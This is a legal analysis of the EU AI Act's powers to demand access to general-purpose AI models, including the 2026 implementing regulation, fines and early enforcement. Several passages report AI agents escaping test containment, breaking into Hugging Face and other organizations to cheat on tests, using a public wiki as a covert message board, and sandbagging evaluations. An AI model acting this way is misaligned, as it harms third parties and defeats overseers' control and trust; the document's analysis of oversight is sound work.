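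The compliance ground can apply to any general-purpose model, however little compute was used to train it. Its condition requires the Commission to request information first. Read literally, the condition also excludes papers that a company volunteers or sends under the code of practice, since the Commission did not gather those under Article 91. A formal request is therefore legally safer for the Commission. It sent such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of press reports.

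The Act does not define "insufficient." A provider that has answered every question could argue that officials do not need access to the model. The Commission could reply that documents cannot prove how a model behaves. That is true of almost any set of documents, so accepting this argument would make the condition easy to meet. A provider that sends evasive answers gives the Commission evidence that the information is insufficient.

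When the Commission investigates systemic risks, it does not have to request documents first or suspect the provider of breaking a rule, so even a company that has met all its obligations may have to give the Commission access to its model. The escalating steps that Lawfare's analysis described are therefore required only when the Commission is checking compliance.

This ground is limited to the models that the Act classifies as posing systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risks as those that are specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights. Those effects only have to be reasonably foreseeable, so officials need not wait for an accident. The European Commission can also designate a model that has not passed the compute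 threshold, and it notes in its published FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

The panel can warn of a concrete risk from any general-purpose model, including one that the Commission has not classified as posing systemic risk. If the model is unclassified, the Commission would have to either classify it before investigating the risk under Article 92, or open a compliance case and start by requesting documents.

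On either ground, the AI Office must consult the Board before it evaluates a model. This goes further than Article 90, which only requires it to inform the Board after an alert, but the Board has no veto. Before requesting access, the AI Office may also hold another structured dialogue with the provider, this time about its internal testing, safeguards against systemic risks and other measures to reduce them. An access request must contain much the same details as a request for information, plus the reasons for it. The duty to give reasons should make the request easier to challenge if the Commission relies on the wrong ground.

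Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act. Until then, the EU can make little use of the compliance ground to demand access to those models.

### What counts as being on the market

Articles 91 and 92 apply to a "general-purpose AI model" and its "provider," and the Act defines both terms by reference to the market. A provider develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

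A company places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU. According to the definitions reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity," whether for payment or free of charge. Paid APIs and free chatbots both count. A preview for a few selected customers in Europe probably counts too, since the definition sets no minimum number of users. A launch confined to the United States does not count. Whether the Commission has any power over a model can therefore depend on exactly which versions are available in Europe. Cornelißen reported that in September 2026 the Commission declined to discuss which versions those were.

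The rules cover a model even if its provider sells only a finished product built on it. Recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, treats a model as on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and made that system available. OpenAI's models would be covered even if the company offered only ChatGPT.

Article 92 is therefore poorly suited to testing models before release. If the duties begin only when a model reaches the market, the Commission cannot use them to examine a model while its provider is still deciding whether to launch it. Early access of the kind AISI and CAISI have obtained would still require the provider's agreement. After launch, officials can ask about internal pre-launch tests, but customers will already have the model.

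### The dispute over internal models

Companies keep some of their most capable models internal for months before releasing them, and never release others. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, connects this to AI systems that help build their successors, which often happens entirely within the developer. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers unreleased models.

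The argument that the law does not cover models before they reach the market starts from its definitions. As Zhang Ying reads them in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, a research model becomes a general-purpose model, and the company its provider, only when the model reaches the market, which means being supplied to others. The duties to document the model, test it and report serious incidents would also begin only then. Zhang regards this as a structural gap in a law written for finished models, and expects lawmakers to fill it eventually with a category of "quasi-provider."

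The Act's article on scope supports the reading that a company's own use of a model does not bring the model under the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording, which covers providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems", but for general-purpose models it mentions only "placing on the market". A company can put a system into service by supplying it for its own use, and lawmakers left that broader phrase out for models.

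In a memorandum on internal deployment, Apollo Research acknowledges this argument but mostly disagrees with it. Employees usually use a model through a chat window or a coding tool. The model and the tool together are an AI system, which the company has put into service for its own use. Apollo Research argues that, under Recital 97, the model inside that system then counts as being on the market.

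Apollo Research also reads the research exemptions narrowly. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is "placed on the market or put into service." If internal deployment puts a system into service, this exemption ends when staff start using it for real work. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This second exemption would be largely unnecessary if the Act already excluded all internal use.

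Recital 97 also supports both sides. It exempts providers from the duties when they use their own models for purely internal processes, but only if these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a company's products would have trouble meeting that test. The recital then states that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, which seems to remove the exemption for the models that matter most. But an earlier sentence, in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, states that the obligations apply "once" a model is placed on the market, so "always" could mean only that no released model with systemic risk is exempt.

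The case for coverage has two weaknesses. First, it relies heavily on a recital, and recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty that its articles do not contain. Second, a company's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if that use is in the EU. An unreleased model might fall under the Act if engineers work with it in Dublin, but probably not if they do so only in San Francisco. The case is strongest for a model with systemic risk that a company's European staff use in their ordinary work, and weakest for a new model under test at an American office.

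The 2026 amendments to the Act did not settle the question. They changed the articles on scope and definitions but not the disputed passages in them. Parliament and the Council had both approved the amendments by the end of June, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July and made the question urgent.

### When a model misbehaves during testing

A company might be testing a new model in a closed environment when the model escapes and breaks into a European firm's network. Whether the definitions cover the model depends on what the company was doing with it, regardless of the damage. If the company was only testing the model before release, the research exemption probably applies, in which case the Commission cannot demand access under Article 92. The company might still face criminal charges or a claim for damages from the European firm.

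The answer could change if employees were also using the model to write software. Recital 97 describes the exempt models as those used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. Under that wording, a model also used for other work would not be exempt, although the definition itself does not include the word "sole". If the company later releases the model in the EU, the Act applies to the model from that day, and officials can ask what happened in the tests.

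An incident can also involve several models. In its report on the Hugging Face break-in, which Andrš quotes, OpenAI attributed the "broadest confirmed role" to an internal-only research model, which implies that other models had smaller roles. If any of those was on the EU market, the Commission could investigate it without settling the dispute. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not require companies to report future ones. Under the current rules, the duty to report could depend on which of a company's models were involved.

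Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission sent its requests for information even though lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. According to Bot Mutiny, the requests cover subjects such as security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Providers already have duties on such matters for their released models, so the Commission can learn much about a company's practices without proving that the Act covers its internal models. But it would need to prove that the Act covers the research model if it wanted to test it, and OpenAI could take the dispute to the Court of Justice.

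### Source code of high-risk systems

The Act regulates AI systems separately from the models inside them. Its strictest rules for systems cover "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or controlling medical devices. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale are safe and lawful, supervise most of these systems. Article 74 of the Act gives them full access to a provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system, where they need it for their work. They can also see the source code, but only under conditions that Article 92 does not set for access to models.

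| | Access to a general-purpose model, Article 92 | Source code of a high-risk system, Article 74(13) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | The Commission, through the AI Office | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
| Grounds | Compliance, if information under Article 91 is insufficient; or systemic risk | The code is necessary to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements |
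| What officials must try first | A request for information, in compliance cases only | Tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documentation |
| Usable from | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |

To get source code, a national authority must meet both conditions, and it must have exhausted the other checks or found them insufficient. Article 92, by contrast, mentions source code as one of several technical means of access and sets no extra test for it. This is partly because one central office handles all general-purpose models, whereas authorities in 27 countries could request the code of a high-risk system, and each additional copy increases the risk of a leak.

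The later dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. It did not postpone Article 74, but authorities can ask for source code only to check compliance with those requirements, so they have nothing to check until the requirements apply. Even then, systems already on the market will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

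The Omnibus did not change Articles 88 to 94, so the conditions for demanding access to a model are the same as in the original Act of 2024. But it gave the AI Office much broader powers over AI systems. The office is now the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or one from the same corporate group, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including critical infrastructure, regulated products and the administration of justice. Digital Policy Alert gives August 2, 2026 as the start date for these powers, the same date as for the powers over models.

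For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to provide access and explanations, make it preserve data, and inspect its premises in the EU. Inspectors may copy records, question staff and seal rooms, though in some countries they need a judge's permission to enter. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5*, which lists the articles on general-purpose models, includes none on inspections. If an authority investigating a high-risk system cannot get information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for it. The European Commission's *Article 75* requires the office to enforce access to that information and, within 30 days, pass on whatever it considers relevant.

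An order for access to a product such as ChatGPT could let the AI Office examine the general-purpose model inside it without first consulting the Board or requesting documents. But the Office can use this power only to supervise the rules for systems, and until December 2027 these consist mainly of bans on certain practices and duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI. An order to check whether a chatbot labels its images properly would be a weak basis for testing whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

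## What an EU access decision can require and what refusal costs

Once the AI Office has grounds to evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access by a decision addressed to the provider. The AI Act contains little detail on what such a decision may contain. Those rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted on July 20, 2026. An implementing regulation sets out how to apply a law that Parliament and the Council have passed, and it cannot add powers to that law.

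The regulation entered into force on August 10, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the power to demand access began to apply. The Commission had published a draft on March 12 and taken comments until April 9. Two trade associations, CCIA Europe (2026) and BSA (2026), wanted narrower powers. BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, welcomed most of the powers and asked for several more (Uuk, 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*).

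### What officials can ask for

Under Article 2 of the regulation, the decision must set out how and by when the provider must give access. The article also lists kinds of access the Commission may require.

| What the decision can require | Why an evaluator would want it |
|---|---|
| API access, with a minimum performance, latency and throughput | To run enough queries in the time available |
| Internal access | To use tools and interfaces that customers do not get |
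| Source code | To check how filters and the company's own tests work |
| Model weights | To fine-tune the model and compute gradients |
| Hosting infrastructure | To confirm that the model under test is the one customers use |
| Inspecting and modifying the system's state during an interaction | To read the model's internal values as it answers, and change them to see what they do |
| No logging of the Commission's access | To keep the provider from learning the test questions |

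Latency is the delay before each answer, and throughput is the number of requests a system can handle in a given time. Both can determine whether a test is feasible. Finding a fault that shows up once in a million inputs takes about three million random queries, as explained earlier. That would take about five weeks at one query per second, but a little over eight hours at 100 per second. The draft's sentence on what a decision must specify, as PPC Land (2026) quotes it, mentioned neither speed nor a time limit.

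The most disputed item was access at "all levels" that the provider grants to its own employees. This wording helps evaluators because they cannot request an internal tool by name if they don't know it exists. BSA objected that the wording could cover any internal access, whether or not the evaluation needed it. AI & Partners, a business association, added that the standard would vary between companies, according to PPC Land.

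The Commission kept employee-level access and added that officials are "not limited to" it. But the final text also requires the access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so providers can argue against the most intrusive demands. To find out whether a model can help someone culture a pathogen, for example, officials may need only an unfiltered API and the right to fine-tune. They would have a stronger case for inspecting the hosting infrastructure if they suspected the company of testing one model and selling another.

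BSA also wanted the Commission to remove model weights from the list. It pointed out that regulators otherwise expect developers to guard their weights closely, and that countries with weaker security might follow the EU in demanding them. In its view, officials could learn everything they needed through a controlled API, joint tests or a secure environment that the developer runs. Uuk replied in effect that tests through an API can miss systemic risks, citing METR's warning that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging."

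The two positions are closer than they look. The experiments described earlier support Uuk's view that evaluators need to do more than prompt the model, but evaluators can do that without taking a copy of the weights. The regulation refers to "access to model weights," which could mean a controlled interface on the provider's servers. But it doesn't rule out a copy, and a copy held by the Commission would give thieves another target.

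BSA objected to the power to modify the system's state, arguing that Article 92 allows officials to evaluate a model but not to intervene in it, and that they might alter a model that customers are using. Changing a model's internal numerical values can show evaluators whether a particular value causes a behavior or merely accompanies it, and they can do this on a separate copy running on the provider's computers. The final text still includes "modify" and does not require a separate copy, so the access decision would have to require one.

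The list omits fine-tuning and versions of the model without safeguards. Uuk had asked the Commission to name such versions. The regulation does forbid constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation," which would seem to include a filter that blocks every question about dangerous biology. A provider might accept that it must switch off a filter, but argue that a version without refusal training is a different model. The Commission could avoid much of this dispute by stating in its decision which version it wants and that it has the right to fine-tune it.

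Providers may not control everything that an access decision can require. Many models run on another company's cloud service, and BSA warned that a provider may have no legal right to let officials into it. BSA proposed limiting access to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, but the Commission did not adopt the proposal. The problem matters less for models with public weights because officials can run these themselves, though they would not learn how other companies have set up the models.

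### The logging dispute and the length of tests

Developers normally record who uses their systems and what those users send. During an evaluation, those records would show the company which questions officials ask, and Uuk feared that the company could adapt the model's behavior to those questions. The company could also train a later version to pass the same tests.

The draft would have let the Commission make providers "disable and remove" logging measures, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The trade associations objected on security grounds. CCIA Europe argued that switching off logs would conflict with the AI Act's cybersecurity duties for models with systemic risk. BSA added that without logs, the provider could not check whether officials had used its code or weights only for the evaluation. The final text drops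 "remove" but keeps "disable."

Both versions allow logging to be switched off only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The Commission could therefore switch off the logs that record prompts and answers but keep those that record who connected and what data was transferred out. The final text would also allow BSA's suggestion, a logging protocol that the two sides agree on beforehand, but nothing obliges the Commission to negotiate one.

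The regulation sets no minimum or maximum length for an evaluation. Uuk wanted the length to match a model's complexity and risk. According to Charnock and colleagues, no leading developer appears to have given outside evaluators more than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. The Commission can demand a longer evaluation if it can justify the length by the evaluation's purpose.

### Independent experts

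The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A unit that small would have trouble testing several leading models at once, but Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

The Commission can recruit evaluators through an open call and keep a standing list for later cases, or hire them under the EU's general financial rules. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. CCIA Europe opposed direct appointment because the panel's main tasks include warning the AI Office about risky models, so a member could vote for an alert about a model and then be paid to evaluate it. The Commission kept this option, which gives it quick access to people it has already vetted.

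To judge whether experts are independent, the Commission must consider any owners, managers, staff or resources they share with a provider, and their contracts with the company concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission only has to weigh these ties, so a researcher who left OpenAI six months ago could still qualify. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency, by comparison, restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years.

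Because few people outside AI companies know how to evaluate the most capable models, Uuk proposed to let experts come straight from industry until August 2028 and to exclude anyone with recent ties only after that. The Commission did not adopt this timetable, but it added a compulsory declaration of interests, which Uuk had found missing from the draft, and a list of grounds for dismissing an expert. It left out his proposed 12-month ban on working for a provider after the appointment, so an expert who hopes for a job at the company under evaluation has a reason to be lenient.

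Providers gained a limited right to object to an expert's appointment. They can submit reasoned observations if they think the expert lacks the required competence or independence, for example if the Commission has missed the expert's ties to a competitor. The Commission may then end the appointment if the evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the expert unsuitable on those grounds. The regulation does not pause the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection.

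CCIA Europe also wanted experts to be appointed only if they could prove they had security measures in place. The regulation requires the Commission to assess beforehand whether the expert has security protocols or access to them, and requires the expert to maintain appropriate ones throughout. It does not define "appropriate," and the word applies both to an expert who reads a few documents and to one who handles the weights of a model that can find flaws in banking software.

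### Trade secrets and access to the file

The AI Act's general confidentiality rules, set out in *Article 78*, apply to everything officials and experts obtain. Officials and experts must protect trade secrets, including source code, and may request only data that is strictly necessary for their task. They must also take adequate cybersecurity measures and delete the data once they no longer need it. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

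A provider's secrets could also reach its competitors. Before the Commission fines a company, it must show the company the evidence, some of which may come from a rival or from a business that builds products on the company's model. Under the regulation, the accused company gets every document that the Commission mentions in its findings, with the secrets blacked out. A small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the company names in advance, can normally see the whole file unredacted, but they cannot show it to the company.

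These outsiders must not be employees of the company. If they join the company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must inform the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them. It never discloses its own internal papers, which may include notes on how officials planned their tests.

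If the Commission asks a company to mark the secrets in a document it supplied and the company does not do so in time, the Commission may treat the document as containing none. If the Commission decides to disclose something the company regards as secret, the company has one week to object. The Commission can overrule the objection in a decision that gives reasons, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing the information. CCIA Europe asked for longer periods in cases with many documents but did not get them.

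A small business that complains about its model supplier has less protection. Uuk warned that the supplier could retaliate by raising prices or cutting off access, and asked the Commission to treat the complainant's identity as confidential by default. The regulation contains no such rule, although a complainant could still claim that its name is confidential information. The regulation also does not require the Commission to publish the findings of an evaluation.

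### From a missed deadline to a fine

A provider that needs more time to provide access to its model can ask for an extension before the deadline expires. The Commission will consider whether a delay would harm the investigation. AI & Partners complained that the draft gave companies no way to contest the terms of access before they had to comply, and the final regulation does not add one. BSA wanted a structured dialogue to be compulsory before every demand, to settle how much access the evaluation needed, but it remains optional for the AI Office.

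Under the European Commission's text of Article 101, a provider risks a fine if it intentionally or negligently fails to make its model available for an evaluation. Even a provider that doesn't refuse outright could be found to have failed to give access if its API is too slow for the tests or still has its filters on, particularly if the decision had specified the speed and the version.

The Commission first opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings, which set out the case against it. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The draft allowed 14, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes that contain only evidence. The provider has no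 right to an oral hearing or an independent hearing officer, both of which BSA described as standard in EU competition cases.

These limits matter more in a dispute over whether the access was good enough than in one over a plain refusal, where the facts are simple. A company defending the access it gave might have to explain within 50 pages how its servers work, why they were slow and why a version without safeguards did not exist.

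The Commission has five years from the end of a refusal to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation, such as a new request for documents or access, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time spent in court does not count. If a provider grants access on March 1, 2027, after refusing it, and the Commission sends another request in 2030, the Commission could fine the provider for the earlier refusal until 2035. Further steps could extend this to 2037, plus any time spent in court. Once the decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the fine.

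If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case. It can reopen the case later, for instance if it learns that the provider gave misleading information. The draft allowed it to do so "at any time." The final version dropped those words after industry protested, but the reasons it lists for reopening a case are still only examples.

### How large the fine can be

The maximum fine depends on the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year:

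maximum fine = the higher of 3% of turnover and €15 million

The maximum fine is €15 million for a provider with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for a larger one. A provider with a turnover of €400 million could therefore be fined up to 3.75% of it, and one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must take into account how serious the refusal was and how long it lasted, so the actual fine may be far lower. It must also consider commitments the provider has made, including under the code of practice.

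The ceiling on fines is based on the previous year's turnover, so it is low relative to the current turnover of a fast-growing company. If turnover rose from €5 billion one year to €20 billion the next, a fine imposed in the second year could be at most €150 million, or 0.75% of that year's turnover. A developer that expects an evaluation to delay a profitable product might consider that fine affordable.

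A penalty for each day of refusal would put more pressure on such a company. Uuk pointed out that Article 101 and the draft both mention "periodic penalty payments" without specifying the grounds, the procedure or a maximum. The final regulation doesn't specify them either. A company could therefore challenge a daily penalty by arguing that no provision authorizes it.

The law on AI systems is clearer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, allows the AI Office to impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on companies whose systems it supervises. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, and after 219 days the total would match the largest fine for refusing access to a model. The regulation does not extend these payments to providers of general-purpose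 models as such.

### Review by the EU courts

A provider can ask the EU courts to annul a Commission decision addressed to it, including one that demands access. Under the EU treaties, bringing a case does not suspend the decision, so the provider has to comply in the meantime unless the court grants an interim order. To get one, the provider must show that complying before the court rules would cause serious and irreparable harm. This would be easier to show for handing over a copy of its weights than for giving API access, because the provider can later close the API but cannot be sure of recovering a leaked file. The provider might also raise wider constitutional and trade objections.

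Article 101 gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" to review fines, which means it can set the amount itself instead of only checking the Commission's reasoning.

### When a provider still refuses

A fine punishes a refusal but doesn't give officials the model. If the provider would rather pay, the Commission's strongest remaining powers concern the provider's access to the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request a provider to:

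- take appropriate measures to comply with the Act's basic duties for general-purpose models;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it; or
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

A provider that ignores a request to restrict, withdraw or recall its model can be fined under Article 101. A restriction might limit the model to certain customers or uses, while a withdrawal would stop its supply. A recall would also reach copies that customers already have. A provider could do all three with a closed model by changing who can use its API in Europe, but it could not recall published weights.

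The second power, to demand specific safeguards, depends on the results of an evaluation, which a provider prevents by refusing access. Article 93 sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, and requires only that these measures be "necessary and appropriate." On a literal reading, a provider that refuses access may avoid a demand for specific safeguards but still lose the right to sell its model. The Commission would have to explain why it was proportionate to take a model off the market without having been able to test it. A refusal alone might not justify removal, but it would carry more weight alongside a serious incident or an alert from the scientific panel.

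A provider can try to avoid this by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If its model has systemic risk, the Commission may make those commitments binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. The provider could, for example, offer to limit who can use the model for laboratory work. Without testing the model, the Commission would have little basis for judging whether that limit was enough, so it may well insist on access as part of the deal.

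In an emergency, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the Act. This power might allow it to act within days against a provider that refused access after a dangerous incident.

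CCIA Europe argued that this power is unlawful because the AI Act provides for interim measures only against AI systems, and an implementing regulation cannot go further than the Act. The objection has some force because the two provisions of the Act that the regulation cites as its basis both refer to "detailed arrangements" for evaluations or fines and do not mention emergency bans. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already covers restrictions on models and that the regulation only makes them available sooner. Until a court decides, any provider subject to such an order has a plausible ground for challenging it.

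CCIA Europe also asked for a right to be heard before the Commission imposes interim measures. The regulation does not add one, but Article 94 of the Act gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation, which include a hearing. In urgent cases, those rules allow an authority to act first and hear the company afterwards. Uuk objected that limiting interim measures to the time before proceedings open is arbitrary, since an investigation can take long enough for new dangers to appear. The Commission kept that limit, so once proceedings are open it would have to rely on Article 93.

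### Whether officials can enter premises

None of these powers lets officials enter a building against the provider's will to access a general-purpose model. A decision could require the provider to give "internal access" at a secure terminal in its own offices. If the provider refused to let officials in, the Commission could fine it or restrict its model, but could not send in the police.

The AI Office has a separate power to inspect companies over their AI systems, and it can get help from the police to do so, but only at premises in the EU. Inspecting a sales office in Dublin would do little to help it examine weights stored in a data center in Texas.

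Some officials want evaluators to work inside AI companies. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office has sought experts' advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026) reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside leading AI developers. Under the current rules, such teams could work at a developer's offices only with the developer's permission.

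## How the EU has used its powers since August 2026

In the first four months of enforcement, the Commission used Article 91 several times to demand information from AI companies. No decision under Article 92 demanding access to a model had become public by December 5, 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Power or duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2 | The Commission's powers over model providers begin to apply | Articles 91 to 93 and 101 |
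| August 24 | The AI Office sends its first requests for information | Article 91 |
| September 7 | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report | Article 55, a duty of the provider |
| By October 9 | The AI Office questions OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents over the summer | Article 91 |
| By November 24 | The Commission asks both companies for more information | Probably Article 91 |
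| December 4 | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings | None yet |

### The first requests

The powers took effect shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

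The AI Office opened a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with providers, and a channel for businesses that build products on other companies' models, so that it would depend less on what companies disclose. The public can also file complaints through another tool, but it covers only the AI systems that the office supervises, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

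Press reports give several dates for the first formal requests. The best supported is August 24, which Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he is close to the companies that received the requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, also said in a Euractiv interview published on August 26 that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week (*EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

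The later dates seem to be when the requests were publicly confirmed. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) gives August 29, the weekend Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn. The Commission confirmed them again on September 1, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

The number of recipients is also unclear. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. But Euractiv gave the figure of 30 only for questions about copyright, and reported that the safety questions went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their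 duties under Article 55, which include assessing and reducing those risks. Most likely, more than 30 companies received questions of some kind, and a smaller, undisclosed number had to answer the ones on safety.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, but Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers had not received the request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. In mid-September, Cornelißen noted that the Commission had still not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one. The Commission was in close contact with both, so they may well have been among the providers that did not. The first requests the two companies are known to have received are those from October.

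### What the Commission asked

The safety questions covered how companies protect their models and buildings to stop people or an AI from stealing a model. Officials also asked how companies respond to safety recommendations from outsiders, how they monitor the use of released models, and how much access they give external evaluators. The answers about access could help the Commission if it later wants to test a model itself, because a developer that already lets outside testers fine-tune its models would find it hard to argue that officials should not be allowed to.

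The formal questions on copyright and transparency went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

Mätzler reports that the letters were headed "Simple request for information." Under EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for giving a false answer to a simple request, but not for leaving it unanswered. Euractiv describes a similar procedure under the AI Act, in which companies have a legal duty to answer, but the Commission must send a second request before it can fine a company for not replying. The August letters were therefore the mildest formal step available, and a company could probably have gained some time by ignoring them.

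### The agent incidents

Over the summer, the Commission's attention shifted from general safety practices to specific incidents. Stan reported that two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, had escaped from a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's working systems to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems. Borak also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models.

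More cases followed in September, and Cornelißen described them in order. On September 5, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used DseWiki, a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission told Reuters that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay." OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it.

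On September 11, researchers published details of an attack that OpenAI agents had carried out in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Regnier said the same day that it was time for providers to "get their house in order," and pointed out that the Commission could evaluate, restrict or recall their models. The Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen. The Commission did not announce that it was using any of these powers.

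### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's next known step was to send formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. It had done so by October 9, when a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe* (2026), described the requests. Several reports instead date them to October 14, when Virkkunen mentioned requests for information in a speech in Dublin and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified the two companies.

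Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the office found insufficient. The Commission has not publicly confirmed this. The companies can now be fined if they give misleading answers to the formal requests. If the Commission finds those answers insufficient too, it will have met the condition for demanding access to a model to check compliance.

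The scientific panel also held a special meeting on October 9. According to the European Commission, the panel discussed models escaping human control, how well people can monitor them, and AI that improves itself. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* states that the panel has since contributed questions to the requests. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to describe every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the escape had affected the EU, and how they had changed their safety and security practices as a result.

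These questions probably belonged to a second round, because the panel contributed them after a meeting, and the press was already reporting the first requests on the day of that meeting. In November a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had asked both companies for additional information (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. It has not published the date of this second request or the text of either request.

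### The position in early December

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Both accounts can be true, since officials can prepare a case before deciding to open it. The Star reported that such requests come before a possible formal investigation, though some earlier articles had said the Commission was already investigating the companies.

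Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's team noticed unusual communications during tests in May but let the training continue, which might support such a case. The Commission would still have to show that the Act's duties applied to the models then, which would be easier for Sol if it was already on the EU market.

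Opening proceedings would start a process that can end in a fine. The Commission would need a separate decision to demand access to a model.

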